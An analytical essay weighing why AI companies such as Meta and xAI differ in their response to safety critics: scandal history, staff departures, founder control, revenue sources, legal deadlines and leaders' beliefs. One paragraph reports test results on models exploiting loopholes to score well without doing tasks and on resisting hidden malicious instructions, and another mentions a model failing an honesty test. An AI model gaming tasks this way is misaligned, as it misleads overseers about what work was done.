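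That doesn't rule out an effect. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though most smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. The scores also vary so much that eight companies are too few to detect even a large effect. By the usual 95% standard, the figures are compatible with a scandal history lowering or raising a company's score by 1.7 points, which is more than the 1.63-point gap between OpenAI and xAI.

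The scores fit the hypothesis better when only the American companies are compared. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no platform scandals, average 2.47, and each scores higher than Google, Meta and xAI, which have them and average 1.33. If scandal history made no difference, the first two would still outscore the other three by chance about one time in ten. This may be the fairer comparison, since the Future of Life Institute warns that Chinese developers work under different rules and expectations. But Anthropic and OpenAI also began as AI laboratories and declared a safety mission from the start, and either fact could explain their lead.

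Google is also a weaker counterexample than it looks. DeepMind was an independent London laboratory when Google bought it in 2014, and its founders were already interested in the dangers of AI. The Index's reviewers saw a gap between what DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says about risk and how Google behaves politically, and they called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". Perhaps Google does resist critics, as the hypothesis predicts, while DeepMind, which has a different past, writes the safety documents.

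Safety grades measure a company's response to criticism only indirectly, so other rankings are useful too. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that xAI scored 14 in the 2025 edition, the same as Midjourney, an image-generator company with no platform scandals like X's. Meta and Google ranked in the middle with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the divide among American companies largely disappears on this measure.

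A company's grade for its practices is evidently a poor guide to how any one of its models behaves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, of how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% of cases, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and OpenAI's best model in 0.8%. But other Google models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions.

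### Changes within half a year

Compared with the six other companies that appeared in both editions, Meta gained about 0.39 points between December 2025 and July 2026, and xAI lost about 0.35. Cambridge Analytica and Twitter's earlier disputes predate both editions, so they can't explain why Meta improved while xAI declined, though they might explain why a company always scores badly.

However, both companies had new scandals in those months. Grok's sexualised images caused outrage in January, and Meta lost two jury trials over young users in March. Both companies should have become less responsive if surviving a scandal simply has that effect, or more responsive if a bad record makes new criticism more damaging, as the crisis-history effect implies.

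The difference fits one version of the hypothesis, in which managers learn from what scandals cost and become more careful after an expensive one and less careful after a cheap one. The verdicts against Meta exposed it to thousands of similar claims, whereas Grok at first gained users and xAI had paid no comparable sum by June. But Meta announced its new safety framework only two weeks after the verdicts, which is hardly enough time to write a framework and test a model under it.

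The verdicts could have influenced Meta's decision to answer the institute's survey, which arrived on 20 April, and so could embarrassment. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that didn't answer the previous edition. In 2026 xAI was the only one that didn't answer, so even if embarrassment influenced Meta, it has not yet led xAI to respond.

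Staff changes fit xAI's decline better. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure in February. Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026) reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left between the merger with SpaceX and May. At least 11 of them went to Meta, though probably too late to have much influence on the framework Meta published in April.

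Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes one former employee who called safety a "dead org at xAI" and another who said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The second claim is overstated, because xAI continued to publish test results with its models. Still, the institute's reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

A history of scandal could weaken criticism in four ways, one of which is by driving out people who care about safety. This may have happened at xAI. The first of these former employees, among others, said that colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content, while Musk attributed some departures to his reorganisation. If the employees are right, these departures are the most plausible form of reputational inoculation at xAI, but they would have resulted from Grok's scandals rather than Twitter's.

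xAI may also have resisted internal criticism before it fell in the ranking. Devin Kim, a former engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank, sued the company in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that he repeatedly complained about Grok's safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could present his concerns to its leaders. No court has tested the claim yet. If it is true, xAI punished an internal critic in the same month it published the Grok 4 Fast card, when its grade was still above Meta's.

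Outsiders would have had trouble noticing this. The institute rated whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria and gave xAI an average of 1.0 out of 10 and Meta 4.7. Meta's higher score is for its written policy rather than for how it treats dissenters.

xAI was also falling behind. The former employee who called safety a dead organisation said the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase", and Max Tegmark told Kulp that competition pushes developers to release products before making them safe. That could explain why xAI neglected safety work. It doesn't explain Meta, which was trying to recover from the disappointing reception of Llama 4 and nevertheless did more.

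### Whose experience counts

Mark Zuckerberg, who led Meta through the scandals, still runs the company but no longer handles AI safety alone. Alexandr Wang, who became chief AI officer in 2025, was running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, during Facebook's worst years. Meta told the institute that it was drafting a procedure for employees to report breaches of its safety framework. Under the draft, reports would go to Wang, to the director of alignment and risk, and to an internal governance group.

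Meta could become more responsive through delegation, even if Zuckerberg's attitude toward his critics doesn't change. He may still regret having accepted so much blame after 2016 but let somebody else decide what an AI safety report should contain, though he could overrule that person. A request that would require Meta to cancel a product launch would be a better test of his attitude, because he would probably decide that one himself.

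The hypothesis is harder to apply to X, because most of the managers who dealt with Twitter's earlier scandals left after Musk bought the company. If past scandals have made xAI less responsive to safety criticism, the effect must come from Musk or from X's audience, and there is little evidence that the audience cares about missing safety documents.

Musk went through several scandals at X between 2022 and 2024, but xAI answered the institute's survey twice in 2025 and stopped only in 2026. If losing advertisers had taught him to ignore people who grade his companies, xAI would probably have ignored the 2025 surveys too, although he may never have seen them.

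Musk has explained his attitude by pointing to a different experience, that of running Tesla and SpaceX. In February 2026 he replied to former employees that everyone's job was safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), a news item from a cryptocurrency exchange. He dismissed separate safety departments as powerless and meant to soothe outsiders, and claimed that Tesla made the safest car and SpaceX the safest rocket without one.

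This lesson comes from engineering rather than scandal, and it could lead Musk to reject safety researchers' advice even if nobody had ever criticised him. It also leaves out the outside checks on his other products. The American government crash-tests cars and can order recalls, and SpaceX needs a licence to launch a rocket, but no American regulator has to approve a new version of Grok.

### Founder control

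A founder who controls most of the shareholder votes can ignore almost anyone, whether or not he has been through a scandal. In 2019, about two thirds of Facebook's outside shareholders voted to replace Zuckerberg with an independent chairman, but the proposal failed because he voted against it. Musk has even stronger control over SpaceX.

xAI's legal status shows how much freedom this gives an owner. The company became a benefit corporation in April 2023, which committed it to having a positive effect on society and the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute, it quietly gave up that status in May 2024 but was still describing itself as a benefit corporation in court a year later. At Anthropic, by contrast, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the power to choose a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority.

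If control is the main cause, a founder with no history of scandal should be as hard to persuade as Zuckerberg. A company controlled by its founder should also change direction abruptly when he changes his mind, even if people still remember a scandal. Meta's improvement after Zuckerberg reorganised its AI work fits that. But Larry Page and Sergey Brin also hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, and Google scored much higher than Meta. Control by one or two people seems to make a company's behaviour depend on what they want, which can differ between companies.

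### Where the money comes from

Companies that sell AI to banks and hospitals have to reassure customers who could suffer from a failure. Companies that make their money from advertising or entertainment face less of this pressure. The transparency ranking gives some support to this idea, since IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Wang has also given a commercial reason for caution, saying of Meta's planned personal assistants that "people aren't going to hire us for the job" unless the company acts responsibly.

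Mistral is an exception, since it sells to businesses and governments but came last in the AI Safety Index. Some large customers also want fewer restrictions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its network and promised AI free of "ideological constraints" on lawful military uses. xAI's contract allows about 3 million military and civilian staff to use the company's tools.

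This explanation can soon be tested because xAI's business is changing. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, for a reported $60 billion in August. It reportedly dropped Grok's companion chatbots in September and broke up the 60-person image and video team in November, and Infobae reports that managers now prefer coding tools and an assistant that carries out tasks by itself. If customers determine how careful xAI is, its safety documents should improve as it courts businesses, but new customers shouldn't make much difference if the cause is its history of scandal, because that history will remain.

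However, the largest customers of SpaceX's AI division don't depend on Grok. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* says that Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month to rent computing capacity. Google also rents capacity. In August Musk reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete".

Anthropic has the best grade in the Index, but as a renter of SpaceX's processors it has no commercial need to know whether Grok is safe. The rent also makes SpaceX less dependent on Grok's reputation. Musk could lose many Grok users over a safety scandal and still report large revenues from AI, so he would be under less pressure even if his attitude to critics stayed the same.

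### Legal deadlines

Laws explain the timing of several safety documents better than criticism does. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI replaced its framework two days earlier. It revised the framework again in June, shortly before the Commission gained the power in August to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had updated their frameworks as such deadlines approached.

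Meta's draft reporting procedure for employees shows the same influence. It covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk, almost the exact phrase used in SB 53. The law also requires an anonymous way to report such dangers, and Meta plans one. The reviewers had been asking for stronger whistleblower protection, but the wording suggests that Meta's lawyers were working from the statute.

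The European law allows much larger fines than the Californian one. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, an amount Meta took in as revenue in less than three minutes in 2025. The European limit for these models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $6 billion for Meta on its 2025 figures. If penalties drive Meta's behaviour, European requirements should affect it much more than Californian ones.

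If legal pressure explains the changes, every company the law covers should make them just before deadlines, whatever its past, and should do no more than the law requires. xAI's frameworks fit that pattern fairly well. But legal pressure doesn't explain why Meta answered a voluntary survey in the same year that xAI stopped participating, because neither California nor the EU required either company to take part.

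Law also can't be the whole reason for the ranking. Mistral operates under the AI Act in its home market but had no published safety framework when the reviewers graded it. China has no binding national rule specifically on the extreme risks that most concern the institute, so DeepSeek may have neglected them mainly because no authority asked it to address them.

### Disagreement on the merits

Meta's leaders may have resisted AI safety researchers because they thought the researchers were wrong. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers can make later systems safe as they develop them, much as they did with jet engines. The institute considered him and Zuckerberg the strongest opponents of existential-risk arguments at any major developer. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of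 global affairs, compared the debate to a moral panic.

Zuckerberg was more selective than LeCun. In a 2024 podcast interview that the Future of Life Institute quotes, he said that concern about biological weapons made "a lot of sense", but put deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks". Meta's first safety framework, published less than a year later, covered biological weapons but not loss of control. The company added loss of control after LeCun left and Wang took over.

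Inoculation alone does not easily explain this. A company that had learned to discount critics should have given less weight to all of their concerns, unless some were much easier to satisfy. Meta instead acknowledged the danger its leader believed in and left out the one he doubted, and its list of dangers changed when the people in charge of its AI changed.

The argument over open models followed a similar course. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that publishing a model's weights made AI safer, since outsiders could examine it and no single company or government could monopolise the technology. He was particularly worried about an untrustworthy group having a powerful system to itself. Safety researchers objected that a developer can't recall weights once somebody has downloaded them, and that users can train the safeguards away.

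By July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its main new model of 2026, though it still releases the weights of other models. Researchers had wanted this caution, but withholding weights also stops competitors from using an expensive model for free, so it is weak evidence that Meta was responding to them.

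Mistral is the clearest case of a company that disagrees with the critics and has no history of scandal. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics" and has called the pursuit of human-level AI pseudo-religious. Its score of 0.33 is what one would expect if developers act mainly on their leaders' beliefs.

Musk's case is the main problem for this explanation. In 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%, so he appears to take the danger seriously, yet xAI got an F. If believing in the danger were enough to produce good safety work, xAI's should have been among the best.

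Musk may instead disagree with researchers about how to make AI safe. He has argued that an AI that seeks the truth is safer than one trained to hold back, and former employees say he regards many safety measures as censorship. If this explains his response to critics, he would resist demands that Grok refuse requests but take complaints about its honesty seriously. Yet xAI released a programming model that failed the honesty test in the company's own framework, which is hard to explain as a disagreement with critics.
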